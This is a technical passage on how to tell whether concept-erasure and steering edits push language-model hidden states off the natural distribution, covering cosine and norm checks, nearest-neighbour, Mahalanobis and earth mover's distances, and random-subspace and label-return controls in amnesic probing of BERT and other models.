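Cosine similarity has another weakness when all hidden states share a large mean. Write each state as h = μ + δ, where μ is the mean and δ is what distinguishes the state from others. Suppose, as an approximation, that the deviations are perpendicular to μ and to each other, and that each has length a‖μ‖. Then

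cosine between two natural states = 1 / (1 + a²),
cosine between a natural state and the mean = 1 / √(1 + a²).

If a is 0.045, the first cosine is 0.998 and the second is 0.999. Replacing a state with the mean would delete everything that distinguishes it from other states, but the cosine with the original would still be 0.999.

Subtracting μ from both vectors before computing the cosine fixes this problem. Under the same assumptions, two unrelated natural states then have a cosine of 0. A state replaced with the mean becomes the zero vector, which makes the loss of information obvious.

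### The check in a study of verbal confidence

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, used norm ratios and cosines to test whether their interventions had produced unnatural states. They studied how the language model Gemma 3 27B reports its confidence in an answer, and found evidence that it stores a confidence estimate at the newline token just after the answer. The check covered three interventions at layer 25:

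- Steering adds a vector that points from low-confidence states towards high-confidence ones, or the reverse.
- Noising replaces a state with the average over 100 trials.
- Patching restores a state from a clean run after corruption of the answer. For this intervention, the check compared the clean state with the corrupted one.

They estimated the natural range by comparing states from different trials, 3,000 in all. The 5th to 95th percentiles ran from 0.997 to 1.000 for cosines and from 0.90 to 1.11 for norm ratios. They report that all three interventions kept cosines above 0.99 and norm ratios between 0.91 and 1.10, and describe both as "well within" the natural range.

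That is true of the norm ratios. But a cosine can be above 0.99 and still be below the natural 5th percentile, and this happened in every case of steering at the higher of the two strengths in the check:

| Token | Direction of steering | Cosine at strength 2 | Cosine at strength 5 | Natural 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newline after the answer | Higher confidence | 0.999 | 0.992 | 0.998 |
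| Newline after the answer | Lower confidence | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| Next token (control) | Higher confidence | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| Next token (control) | Lower confidence | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.997 |

The differences look tiny because the shared mean pushes every cosine towards 1. A cosine of 0.992 is an angle of about 7 degrees, while 0.998 is less than 4 degrees. At strength 5, steering adds a vector 15% as long as the hidden state. By the approximation above, natural states with a cosine of 0.998 between them deviate from the mean by only about 4.5% of its length, so the added vector is much longer than the usual differences between trials.

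The noising results show that a state can lose everything specific to its trial and still have a high cosine with the original. Replacing the newline's state with the average gives a cosine of 0.999 and a norm ratio of 0.995, both well inside the natural range. We would expect roughly these values for any set of states dominated by a shared mean. A cosine inside the natural range shows only that the edit rotated the state by no more than the usual angle between trials. The edit may still have moved the state in a direction in which natural states do not vary.

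Kumaran and colleagues also point out that the shifts were similar at the newline and at the next token, but only interventions at the newline affected confidence. In the patching experiment, restoring the newline's state recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token's state recovered none. This is good evidence against the idea that any disturbance of a given size changes the output. It is weaker evidence against the idea that distribution shift at the newline caused the effect, because later layers that read confidence from the newline may be affected by unnatural states there but not at the next token.

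Their main conclusion does not depend on this check. They also swapped newline states between trials, and the reported confidence moved towards that of the trial the state came from. Each inserted state was natural, although its combination with the rest of the prompt was not.

### Distances to nearby natural activations

The k-nearest-neighbour score measures how far an erased state lies from the natural states closest to it. With k = 1, it is the distance to the closest natural state. If the natural states in the four-point network formed small clusters around the four points, an unedited state would have a neighbour very close to it, while the erased state (0, 1) would be about 1 unit from the nearest cluster.

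The score works less well in many dimensions, because small differences in hundreds of coordinates can outweigh a large difference in one. Suppose a state has 768 uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1, and is five standard deviations from the mean in one coordinate but ordinary in the rest. It is typically about 39.5 from an unrelated natural state, while two unrelated natural states are typically about 39.2 apart. The average over a large test set might reveal the difference, but the score could hardly identify an individual state as unusual.

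The score can fall when the eraser removes more directions. If INLP removes 360 of these coordinates by setting them to their means, the typical distance from an erased state to an unrelated natural state is √(2 × 408 + 360) = 34.3. The erased states are closer to natural states than natural states are to each other, so a test with only an upper threshold would accept all of them. Real hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, so the size of the effect depends on which directions the eraser removes.

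The local-PCA residual measures departures from the directions in which nearby natural states vary. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions of greatest variance in a set of points. In the version that Grant and colleagues use, the experimenter takes the neighbours of each reference state xᵢ and keeps enough principal directions to explain at least 95% of their variance. With Pᵢ as the projection onto those directions, the score for an edited state v is

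min over i of ‖(I − Pᵢ)(v − xᵢ)‖.

Movement along the local directions does not affect the score, however large it is. If each point in the four-point network were replaced by a small round cloud of points, PCA would keep both directions, and every point in the plane, including (0, 1), would have a residual of zero.

The estimate also needs many neighbours. Liu and Chen use 30, which span at most 29 directions after centring, so in a space of several hundred dimensions even natural states may have large residuals. This may be why the local-PCA and nearest-neighbour scores performed almost identically in their language-model experiments, where neither reliably identified harmful shifts. Avitan and colleagues, who use local PCA to constrain erasure, set the number of directions from an estimate of the data's intrinsic dimension, with a minimum of eight. They warn that local PCA becomes less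 accurate where natural states are sparse or the manifold curves sharply. Erased states may well land in sparse regions, which would make the score least reliable for the states it is meant to measure.

Grant and colleagues also define two related scores. One of them, local linear reconstruction error, measures how well a weighted combination of neighbours, with weights summing to 1, can reproduce the state. It is zero for (0, 1), which is the average of (1, 1) and (−1, 1).

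Kernel density estimation places a Gaussian bump on every reference state and adds them up, so the result depends on the width of the bumps. Silverman's rule, a common formula for the width, gives about 0.98 standard deviations for a million samples in 768 dimensions. If natural states form two tight clusters at −1 and 1 along some direction, bumps this wide fill the gap, and the estimated density is slightly higher at the midpoint than at either cluster. Grant and colleagues mention cross-validation as another way to choose the width.

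### Why Mahalanobis distance cannot detect a gap

LEACE can never increase a state's Mahalanobis distance, even when the edited state lands in an empty gap between clusters.

If the covariance matrix Σ is invertible and y = W(h − μ) is the whitened state, with W = Σ^(−½), then D²(h) = ‖y‖².

LEACE maps h to r(h) = h − W⁻¹PW(h − μ), where P is an orthogonal projection. Subtracting μ and multiplying by W gives

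W(r(h) − μ) = W(h − μ) − PW(h − μ) = (I − P)y.

In whitened coordinates, LEACE therefore removes the part of y that lies in the column space of P. That part is perpendicular to what remains, so by Pythagoras' theorem

D²(r(h)) = ‖(I − P)y‖² = ‖y‖² − ‖Py‖² ≤ D²(h).

The same argument works when Σ has no inverse, as long as h lies in the subspace that the natural states span. The proof does not show whether natural states occur near r(h), because it uses only the mean and covariance, which do not determine whether the data form one cloud or several clusters with empty space between them.

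In the four-point network, the mean is zero and the covariance matrix is the identity, so Mahalanobis distance is ordinary distance from the origin. Erasure reduces this distance from √2 to 1, even though the erased state lies in a gap that contains no natural activations.

| Statistic for an edit of (1, 1) | Erased state (0, 1) | Swapped state (−1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Norm ratio | 0.71 | 1 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.71 | 0 |
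| Distance to the nearest natural state | 1 | 0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1 | 1.41 |
| Local linear reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

The average size of the fall is also known in advance. Whitened coordinates each have variance 1, so D² averages d over natural states, and an erasure of rank k lowers that average by exactly k. A LEACE eraser that removes 17 of 768 dimensions lowers it from 768 to 751, whatever the concept and the shape of the data. Using average D² to compare LEACE with another eraser therefore favours LEACE by construction.

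Estimating μ and Σ from a separate sample of natural states, rather than the sample used to fit the eraser, can slightly increase the measured distance. This does not solve the problem, because the new estimates do not capture the gap either.

It is better to use a separate mean and covariance for each class. Suppose each of the four points becomes a round cloud with a standard deviation of 0.1. The class with x₁ near 1 then has mean (1, 0), with a variance of 0.01 in x₁ and 1.01 in x₂. Using this mean and covariance, the erased state (0, 1) is about 10 from the class, while a natural member is typically about 1.4 away. By symmetry, the erased state is also about 10 from the other class, so it does not belong to either.

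This works only if the gaps lie between labelled classes. Estimating a covariance matrix for every class also takes a lot of data, since the matrix has no inverse if the class has fewer tokens than the hidden state has dimensions. Liu and Chen avoid the inversion problem by computing Mahalanobis distance in the 200 principal directions with the most variance. They add the part of the state outside those directions, scaled by the smallest variance they kept.

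### Earth mover's distance

All the scores so far apply to individual states, so a set of erased states can score well on every one and still differ from the natural set. For example, an eraser that moved every state to the same natural state would get a nearest-neighbour score of zero.

Earth mover's distance (EMD) compares the two sets as a whole. It is the average distance that points must travel to turn one sample into the other, under the cheapest possible assignment. For two samples of n states each,

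EMD = min over π of (1/n) Σᵢ ‖hᵢ − h'_π(i)‖,

where π pairs each natural state with a different edited state. Because each natural state needs its own partner, EMD increases if the erased states lack the variety of the natural ones. In the example from *LEACE* in which an orthogonal projection turned four natural states into two copies each of (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the nearest-neighbour distance is zero for every erased state, but the EMD is 1.

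EMD gives little information about rare failures. If 1% of states move by 10 units and the rest don't move, EMD rises by at most 0.1. In high dimensions, EMD also depends heavily on sample size, and even two samples from the same distribution can be far apart, so the baseline must use the same number of states as the erased comparison. A projection that shrinks the states can push EMD below the baseline, as it can with nearest-neighbour distances, and this also indicates a shift.

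### A classifier for erased and natural states

The experimenter can also train a classifier to tell erased states from natural ones and test it on new inputs. With equal numbers of each, accuracy near 50% means this classifier found no usable difference.

A linear classifier is a poor choice for distinguishing erased states from natural ones. LEACE leaves the overall mean of the states unchanged, as does any projection centred on the mean, so a linear classifier trained with a convex loss will fail to separate the two sets however far individual states have moved.

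Nonlinear classifiers can use differences in variance. Avitan and colleagues report a parallel case in which the classifier predicts concept labels. After LEACE, a small neural network was still about 19 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common label, on average across 39 combinations of model and concept. Also removing the two directions in which the variances of the two classes differed most cut the margin to about 9 points.

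However, a nonlinear classifier can be too sensitive. A projection gives every erased state exactly the same value along each removed direction, while natural states vary there, so a sufficiently flexible classifier can detect the edit almost perfectly, even if the natural variation is tiny and irrelevant to later layers. Hiding the removed coordinates from the classifier doesn't help, because an orthogonal projection leaves all the perpendicular coordinates unchanged, so the classifier would have nothing to detect.

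Training the classifier on states from later layers is more informative. If it can separate erased from natural runs there, the edit has affected later computation. But losing a concept that the model uses should also affect later computation, so accurate classification there does not favour off-manifold activations over concept loss as the explanation.

### Measured divergence for other interventions

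Grant and colleagues measured divergence for three interventions in language models, using EMD on the full hidden states as their main statistic:

- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average states of two conditions. They tested it in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using 100 contexts and four token positions at each layer, and averaged the EMD over layers.
- A sparse autoencoder rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few learned features. They replaced 2,000 states from layer 25 of the same model with their reconstructions.
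- Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a subspace that represents a variable and swaps its value between inputs. They compared 1,000 edited states with 1,000 natural ones in a 7-billion-parameter model based on Llama.

Each edited state had a natural counterpart it was meant to match. In mean-difference patching, for example, the counterpart came from an input where the swapped condition actually held. The baseline was the EMD between a natural sample and these counterparts, which keeps differences in the choice of inputs from being mistaken for divergence.

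For all three methods, the edited states were further from the natural sample than the baseline was. Grant and colleagues chart the language-model distances and stress that divergence alone doesn't invalidate a method. They also found that the layer with the lowest EMD for mean-difference patching did not necessarily look the least divergent in a plot of the first two principal components.

One experiment used a small network trained on artificial 18-dimensional states, in which two coordinates determined the correct class and the other 16 were noise. Along the two relevant coordinates, ordinary distributed alignment search (DAS) produced an earth mover's distance (EMD) of 0.032 between edited and natural states. A version trained to keep edited states close to natural ones reduced this to 0.007. Both versions changed the network's answer as intended in more than 99% of cases, so the success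 rate gave almost no indication of how far the edited states were from natural ones.

Divergence was more informative about performance on new classes. Across 30 training runs, those with higher EMD on the training classes tended to have lower accuracy on classes not used to train the alignment, and EMD explained 73% of the variance in that accuracy. But the runs covered three training objectives, so other differences between the objectives may explain part of the relationship.

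Grant and colleagues found that divergence is common when researchers edit hidden states, but they did not test erasure, so they provide no estimate for INLP, mean projection or LEACE. Their baseline would also need adapting. For a concept such as part of speech, an erased state has no natural counterpart, so it has to be compared with held-out natural states from all the classes.

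## Removing equally many random directions and giving the concept back

Projecting out a concept removes information and also shifts activations away from natural ones, so even a large shift may not be the cause of the damage. To separate the two effects, most researchers use two controls that Elazar and colleagues introduced with amnesic probing. One removes the same number of random directions, and the other gives the concept's labels back to the model after erasure.

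### The original experiment

Elazar and colleagues tested BERT-base, whose hidden states have 768 dimensions. They chose six properties of words: dependency label (the word's grammatical relation to another word, such as subject or object), fine-grained part of speech, coarse part of speech, named-entity type, whether the word begins a phrase, and whether it ends one. For each property, they ran INLP until a new probe scored within one percentage point of always guessing the most common label. They then measured how often the edited model predicted the right word. Without an edit, BERT's accuracy is about 94% in the unmasked setting, where the input includes the word to be predicted, and about 57% in the masked setting, where a placeholder replaces it.

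For its random control, Amnesic Probing generates one random vector per label in every round and builds the projection the same way as INLP. If random removal does less damage than INLP, the paper concludes that the concept's directions are important for word prediction. Otherwise, it concludes that there is no evidence that the model uses the property.

These are the unmasked results, as percentages of words predicted correctly. The last column belongs to the control that returns the labels.

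| Property | Directions removed | No edit | Random directions removed | Concept erased | Erased, labels returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 94.12 | 12.31 | 7.05 | 73.78 |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 94.12 | 56.47 | 12.31 | 92.68 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 94.12 | 89.65 | 61.92 | 97.26 |
| Named-entity type | 133 | 94.00 | 92.56 | 83.14 | 96.06 |
| Phrase start | 36 | 94.00 | 93.75 | 94.21 | 96.96 |
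| Phrase end | 22 | 94.00 | 93.86 | 94.32 | 96.93 |

Erasing coarse part of speech lowers word-prediction accuracy by 32.2 points, while removing 264 random directions lowers it by 4.5. Erasing phrase boundaries slightly raises word-prediction accuracy, even though a linear probe can detect them with about 84% accuracy.

The damage also varied by part of speech. In the masked setting, erasing coarse part of speech cut accuracy on determiners from 82.29% to 16.64% and on conjunctions from 78.01% to 4.28%, but on nouns only from 42.91% to 34.26%. Removing random directions instead left accuracy on determiners at 83.53%. After the erasure, BERT often predicted content words in place of function words, such as "rotate" where the text had "and". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, the number of predictions that a tagger classified as nouns or verbs rose from 200 to 3,982.

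Elazar and colleagues also erased single distinctions, such as determiner against everything else, using 60 rounds of INLP for each. Erasing the determiner distinction lowered performance by 5.94 points and erasing the adjective distinction lowered it by 1.03, while random removal never lowered it by more than 0.92. Since the number of rounds was the same, the difference between determiners and adjectives can't be due to the number of directions removed. Erasing other concepts is therefore a useful control, and unlike random removal, it removes directions along which hidden states differ systematically.

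### What the last layer leaves downstream

All of these edits are at BERT's last layer. Elazar and colleagues describe the rest of the model as a multiplication by the embedding matrix E, which has one row for each word in the vocabulary. The word scores are s = Eh + b. If μ is the mean hidden state, the scores after a projection are

s' = Eh + b − EUUᵀμ − EUUᵀ(h − μ).

The final term depends on the input and removes the erased directions' contribution to each prediction. Subtracting the constant EUUᵀμ raises the scores of some words and lowers those of others throughout the text. The mean state probably favours common words such as "and" and "the". If so, removing part of it would push predictions towards content words even if the state had lost no information about part of speech. Repeating the experiment with a centred projection would show how much of the function-word result comes from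 this constant.

With only a matrix multiplication left, no later layer can react to an unnatural state, so a hidden pathway can't explain these results. However, BERT's standard output head applies a small nonlinear layer before the multiplication, and that layer could react if the erasure comes before it.

Elazar and colleagues also edited earlier layers one at a time. Distribution shift could explain more of these results, because the remaining layers have to process the edited states. In the masked setting, coarse part of speech mattered most around layer 3 and at layer 12. In the unmasked setting it mattered most at layer 11, where erasing it lowered word prediction by 40.99 points. When they erased it from any of the first seven layers in this setting, new probes could still detect it in later layers, with accuracy only 5.72 to 12.69 points below normal. A drop in word prediction after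 such an edit therefore doesn't mean that the concept was missing when the model made its prediction.

### When the random control removes the concept too

On average, a random subspace of rank k contains a share k/d of the squared length of any fixed direction. For coarse part of speech this share is 264/768, or 34%, so most of any concept direction survives the control. For dependency labels it is 738/768, or 96%, so the control removes most of the concept along with nearly everything else in the state, and both conditions approach the accuracy of a model with no information about its input. Their accuracies of 7.05% and 12.31% are only about five points apart, and both are so far below 94.12% that the gap is weak evidence about dependency labels in particular.

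In the masked setting, Elazar and colleagues count 820 directions for dependency labels, more than the state has dimensions. A set of 820 random vectors almost surely spans the whole space, so projecting them out turns every state into the zero vector, and BERT makes the same prediction for every input, with an accuracy of 4.67%. INLP gives the same accuracy and the same average divergence from the original predictions, so it apparently removed everything too. If both projections leave only the zero vector, their outputs must match whether or not BERT uses dependency labels.

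Comparing INLP with random removal after each round avoids part of this problem. Elazar and colleagues did this for masked-word prediction, and accuracy fell more steeply with INLP than with random directions. But the comparison works best in the early rounds, when much of the concept is still in place.

When few directions are removed, the control fails for the opposite reason. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) applied amnesic probing to natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, and found that removing small numbers of random directions consistently had no effect on performance. Twelve random directions in a 768-dimensional space capture on average 1.6% of the squared length of any given direction, so a rank-12 concept eraser can easily reduce performance more than the control does. A larger drop shows that the concept's directions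 matter more than arbitrary ones, but not whether they matter because of the information in them.

### Drawing the random subspace

Elazar and colleagues state that their random vectors come from "a uniform distribution", without giving its range. If each coordinate is uniform between −1 and 1, the vectors have almost no preferred direction. If each is uniform between 0 and 1, every coordinate averages ½ and all the vectors lean towards (1, 1, …, 1). The expected product of two independent coordinates is ¼ and the expected square of one is ⅓, so the cosine between two vectors is about ¼ / ⅓ = 0.75.

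Twelve such vectors would span a subspace containing about 97% of the squared length of the all-ones direction, so every draw would remove nearly all of that direction. This may matter little for BERT, because its layer normalisation subtracts the average coordinate from each state, which leaves nothing along the all-ones direction until learned constants rescale and shift the coordinates. The shared direction could make every draw nearly the same control when only one or two random directions are removed, but it hardly matters when hundreds are.

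The following procedure avoids the problem:

1. Find the number of dimensions r that the concept eraser really removes. If P is the matrix that multiplies the state, r = d − trace(P), because the trace of a projection equals its rank. This also works for an oblique projection such as LEACE.
2. Fill a matrix with d rows and r columns with independent draws from a standard normal distribution.
3. Make the columns perpendicular and of length one, for example with a QR decomposition, and call the result Q. No subspace of rank r is then more likely than another.
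4. Use h − QQᵀ(h − μ) if the concept eraser leaves the mean in place, and h − QQᵀh if it doesn't.
5. Run the edited model on the same tokens as in the concept condition, and repeat with new draws.

Counting the vectors that INLP lists, instead of computing r, can reverse the result of the control.

### A reproduction with three erasers

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer repeated the experiment for dependency labels and both sets of part-of-speech tags. They compared INLP, mean projection and LEACE, each with a random control that removed the number of directions listed for that method. Without an edit, accuracy in the unmasked setting was again 94.12%.

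| Eraser | Condition | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Concept | 8.74 | 14.60 | 72.95 |
| INLP | Random | 4.67 | 4.86 | 90.21 |
| Mean projection | Concept | 79.49 | 65.39 | 86.87 |
| Mean projection | Random | 93.98 | 93.85 | 94.05 |
| LEACE | Concept | 86.82 | 70.96 | 90.18 |
| LEACE | Random | 93.71 | 94.01 | 93.95 |

With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than erasing the concept for two of the three properties. With mean projection and LEACE, erasing the concept did more damage for all three, and the masked setting gave the same pattern. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that INLP can't establish a causal link between dependency labels or fine part of speech and word prediction, whereas the other two erasers can.

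A flaw in the control may partly explain INLP's failure. For dependency labels, INLP listed 779 directions, but 779 random vectors span all 768 dimensions, so removing them sets every state to zero. The 4.67% in the table is the accuracy of a model with all-zero states, and Elazar and colleagues report the same figure for 820 directions. INLP itself lowered the measured rank of the states only from 739 to 110. The control removed more than INLP did because it matched the number of listed directions rather than the reduction in rank.

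Two studies reached opposite conclusions about fine part of speech in the same model because they removed different numbers of directions. Elazar and colleagues removed 585 directions in 13 rounds of INLP, which left an accuracy of 12.31%, while removing as many random directions left 56.47%. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues needed 17 rounds, probably because of chance variation in how INLP trains its probes, and removed 765 directions. Accuracy after INLP was similar, at 14.60%, but accuracy after random removal fell to 4.86% because only three dimensions remained.

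For coarse part of speech, INLP did far more damage than the control, even though it lowered the measured rank by only 198 while the control removed 240 dimensions. This mismatch makes the INLP result more convincing. The two edits also left states of similar length. The average cosine similarity between original and edited states, which for these projections equals the ratio of their lengths, was 0.80 for INLP and 0.83 for the random directions.

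The other cosines in their appendix show how much further the concept erasers moved the states than random directions did. For dependency labels, fine tags and coarse tags respectively, mean projection gave 0.83, 0.80 and 0.91, while its random controls gave 0.97, 0.96 and 0.99. We would expect the controls to be this close to 1, because removing k random directions from a d-dimensional state leaves about √(1 − k/d) of its length. LEACE gave 0.92, 0.95 and 0.89. The last two figures may be swapped, because their random controls are listed as 0.99 for 45 directions and 0.97 for 12, and removing more directions should give a smaller cosine.

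The measured ranks are only approximate. Mean projection appears to raise the rank by 17 for coarse part of speech, which a linear map can't do. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues suggest that the projection may have removed noise. More likely, it lowered the numerical software's threshold for counting a dimension. That threshold is a tiny fraction of the largest variation in the data, so removing a very large component can make the software count dimensions whose variation was previously too small.

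### Giving the labels back

The random control can't show whether an eraser removed only its target. To test this, Elazar and colleagues attached 32 extra numbers to each erased state, using a different set for each value of the concept. They froze the rest of the network and trained these numbers together with an enlarged output matrix. If accuracy returns, losing the concept is enough to explain the damage. If it doesn't, the eraser also removed something else that the model's predictions depend on.

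With labels, accuracy for coarse part of speech rose from 61.92% to 97.26%, above the unedited model's 94.12%, so the unedited model is too low a standard. Elazar and colleagues mention in a footnote that adding the labels to unerased states and retraining raises accuracy by three to four points, so the proper ceiling is about 97% to 98%. Coarse part of speech reaches this ceiling, but fine part of speech stays about five points below it and dependency labels more than 20 points below. Elazar and colleagues attribute the shortfall for dependency labels partly to the large number of directions removed.

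In the masked setting, the labels give the model new information because it can't see the word whose part of speech they reveal. Accuracy for coarse part of speech rose to 66.49%, almost ten points above the unedited model. For fine part of speech, it reached 59.51% after INLP, compared with 56.98% for the unedited model. This is still not a full recovery, since Dobrzeniecka and colleagues reached 66.95% with labels after mean projection.

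In their unmasked experiments, retraining with labels gave the following results:

| Eraser | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 87.06 | 92.23 | 96.56 |
| Mean projection | 96.75 | 96.81 | 96.80 |
| LEACE | 96.58 | 96.83 | 96.79 |

Each eraser's states received the same labels and the same kind of retraining, so the lower figures for INLP are good evidence that it destroyed more information besides the concept. The size of the recovery is harder to interpret because Dobrzeniecka and colleagues had to remove part of the output step to attach the labels. For mean projection on dependency labels, this removal lowered accuracy from 79.49% to 0.24%, so the later rise to 96.75% includes both the repair of the output step and the return of the concept.

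### Retraining without the labels

Retraining also lets the output step adapt to the shifted states, and the results for dependency labels suggest this adaptation is substantial. In the original study, accuracy rose from 7.05% to 73.78% after retraining with labels. There are only 41 dependency labels, so a model that saw only the label could predict at most 41 different words, and the 41 most common words and punctuation marks make up only around half of English text. Much of the recovered accuracy must therefore have come from what remained of the hidden state, which the original output matrix could not use properly. Some of the recovery may still have needed the labels, for example where the remaining state narrowed the choice to two words and the label determined which was correct.

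The comparison of mean projection with LEACE is more direct, because at a single layer they differ only in where they put the states, which a retrained linear output step can correct for. If displacement caused the gap between the two erasers, retraining should close it, and it did. Before retraining, LEACE was ahead by 7.33 points for dependency labels, 5.57 for fine part of speech and 3.31 for coarse part of speech. After retraining with labels, they were at most 0.17 points apart. In the masked setting, gaps of 1.88 to 3.59 points shrank to at most 0.31. The labels may have hidden some remaining difference by bringing both erasers close to the ceiling, but it is hard to see how lost information could explain gaps that disappear this completely.

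Neither study reports accuracy after retraining on erased states without labels. This missing condition matters because it shows how much of the damage adaptation can repair by itself. Suppose erasure lowers accuracy from 90% to 60%, and retraining with labels restores it to 90%. This looks like a clear case of lost information. But if retraining without labels reaches 85%, then 25 of the 30 lost points came back although the concept did not. A complete test would retrain the output step in four conditions:

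| State | Retrained without labels | Retrained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | A | B |
| Erased | C | D |

A − C is the damage that adaptation can't repair, and B − D is the damage that remains even when the model has the labels. The gain from returning the concept is D − C. Labels can also help on natural states, so the lost-information explanation holds only if D − C is clearly larger than B − A. Giving the model shuffled labels instead of no labels would keep the number of trainable parameters equal.

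*LEACE* contains a small example of condition C. A classifier predicted people's professions from BERT's representations of their biographies with 79.3% accuracy. Erasing gender from the representations lowered accuracy to 77.3%. Refitting the classifier on the erased representations raised it to 78.1%, recovering 0.8 of the 2.0 lost points without returning any gender labels.

The classifier identified professions correctly at different rates for women and men. Erasure had reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but refitting raised it again to 0.158. Recovery without labels can therefore mean that the retrained part has found a substitute for the concept, not just that it has adapted to displaced states. Retraining more layers increases this risk, because more layers can extract more of what a linear eraser leaves behind.

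### Erasing part of speech before every layer

*LEACE* also includes a random control in its experiment on erasing part of speech before every layer. The control projects out a random subspace of the same rank at each layer, with a new subspace for each batch of text. The loss is in bits per byte, and lower is better. The last column gives the loss of a model that predicts tokens only from how common they are.

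| Model | No edit | Random subspace | LEACE | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

*LEACE* takes the contrast with random erasure as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information. That reliance probably explains part of the increase. But three of the Pythia models predicted worse than token frequencies alone, and all seven models did with SAL, the orthogonal eraser. Lacking part-of-speech information can't by itself make a model worse than one that ignores context. The excess must come from later computation that turned the edited states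 into confidently wrong predictions, which points to spoofing or distribution shift.

The random control misses this because it hardly disturbs the models. It removes about 17 dimensions, which is less than 0.5% of a 4,096-dimensional state and 2% of the state in the smallest Pythia model, the only one where random erasure raised the loss noticeably. The control also removes the same subspace at every layer, while LEACE fits a new eraser at each layer and may remove different directions each time. Drawing a separate random subspace for each layer would match LEACE more closely.

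In its single-layer experiments on unmasked BERT, *LEACE* found that erasing part of speech with its own method did little damage before layer 8 and the most at layer 11, where Elazar and colleagues also found the largest effect. INLP did the most damage at layer 6. The random control had rank 18, close to the 17 dimensions LEACE removed but far below the 360 INLP removed, so INLP's peak at layer 6 may partly reflect the size of the edit.

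Another way to check an all-layer erasure is to test whether unrelated information survives it. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) used LEACE at every layer to erase syntactic concepts from models trained for translation and semantic parsing. It then tested whether a linear classifier could still translate individual words from the encoder's final states. To confirm the erasure, it trained new probes and measured the share of sentences in which they labelled every word correctly, which was 0% in almost all conditions and at most 9.7%. This standard is lenient, and accuracy per word would be more informative, because a probe that labels each word correctly 60% of the time, independently, would get all of a ten-word sentence right only 0.6% of the time.

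### How many random subspaces a claim needs

A single random subspace may happen to be unusually harmless or harmful. With n independent draws, let T₀ be the damage from erasing the concept and T₁ to Tₙ the damage from the random subspaces. The empirical p-value is

p = (1 + number of draws with Tᵢ ≥ T₀) / (n + 1).

If the concept's subspace were no different from the n random ones, each of the n + 1 subspaces would be equally likely to do the most damage when removed. The concept's subspace would then rank first with probability 1/(n + 1), which is the smallest p-value the test can give.

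| Random draws | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 19 | 0.05 |
| 99 | 0.01 |
| 999 | 0.001 |

Testing several concepts or layers requires more draws. Six properties at each of 12 layers make 72 comparisons. Dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by 72, a standard correction for multiple tests, raises the minimum to 1,439 draws per comparison. This is practical at the last layer, because the experimenter can store the hidden states once and repeat only the projection and the output step. Editing an early layer requires running the rest of the network again for each draw.

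An experiment with a single direction shows how easily two kinds of p-value can be confused. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) studied why Llama 3.3 70B responds to some requests with a clarifying question. He took the difference in mean hidden state at layer 40 between prompts that did and did not lead to such questions, and projected this direction out at all 80 layers. He fitted the direction on half of 100 prompts and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves.

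Removing the fitted direction reduced clarifying questions from 21 to 9 of 50 responses in one half and from 23 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction left them at 19 and 23, though it changed the wording of most responses. Jalal-Kamali reports p-values of 0.004 and 0.0000076 for the fitted direction against no edit. These measure how reliably that one direction changes the response from prompt to prompt, not how unusual it is among possible directions. With one random direction per half, the smallest possible p-value for the comparison among directions is 0.5. In a separate test of whether a probe could predict the behaviour, he shuffled the labels 200 times and obtained p ≈ 0.005, which is 1/201.

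Besides the random control, his case for the direction rests on a second experiment. He added the direction to the hidden states at different strengths, positive and negative, and the rate of clarifying questions moved steadily from 0% to 86%. General damage to the model would be unlikely to produce a steady change in both directions. Giving the random direction "equal norm" does not strengthen the control, because a projection gives the same result whatever the length of the vector that defines it.

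A large effect can still be convincing with few draws if random subspaces of the same rank give nearly identical results. In the reproduction by Dobrzeniecka and colleagues, the random controls for mean projection and LEACE removed equal numbers of directions, so they are two draws of the same control for each property. Their results differ by at most 0.27 points, while erasing the concept lowered scores by 3.9 to 28.7 points. More draws would almost certainly not change that comparison. More draws would matter for the phrase boundaries in the original study, where erasing the concept raised accuracy by 0.21 and 0.32 points and random removal lowered it by 0.25 and 0.14. Differences of that size could come from the choice of random directions.

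## Matching the control on more than the number of directions

Erasing a concept usually changes the hidden states much more than removing the same number of random directions. The concept eraser may therefore do more damage simply because it subtracts more from each state. Drawing more random subspaces does not fix this, because nearly all of them subtract equally little.

### Removed energy

A projection through the origin that removes a unit direction u subtracts (uᵀh)u from each state. The removed energy is the average squared length of what it subtracts:

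E[(uᵀh)²] = uᵀΣu + (uᵀμ)².

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the natural activations and μ is their mean. The variance along u contributes uᵀΣu, and the mean contributes (uᵀμ)², which disappears if the experimenter centres the projection on μ. For several perpendicular directions, the total removed energy is the sum of the energies along each direction. For any eraser, including an oblique one such as LEACE, the experimenter can estimate the removed energy by averaging ‖h − h'‖² over a sample.

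A direction u chosen uniformly at random has average energy E‖h‖²/d, which is 1/d of the states' mean squared length. Concept directions often have far more energy, because class means tend to differ along directions where the states vary a lot.

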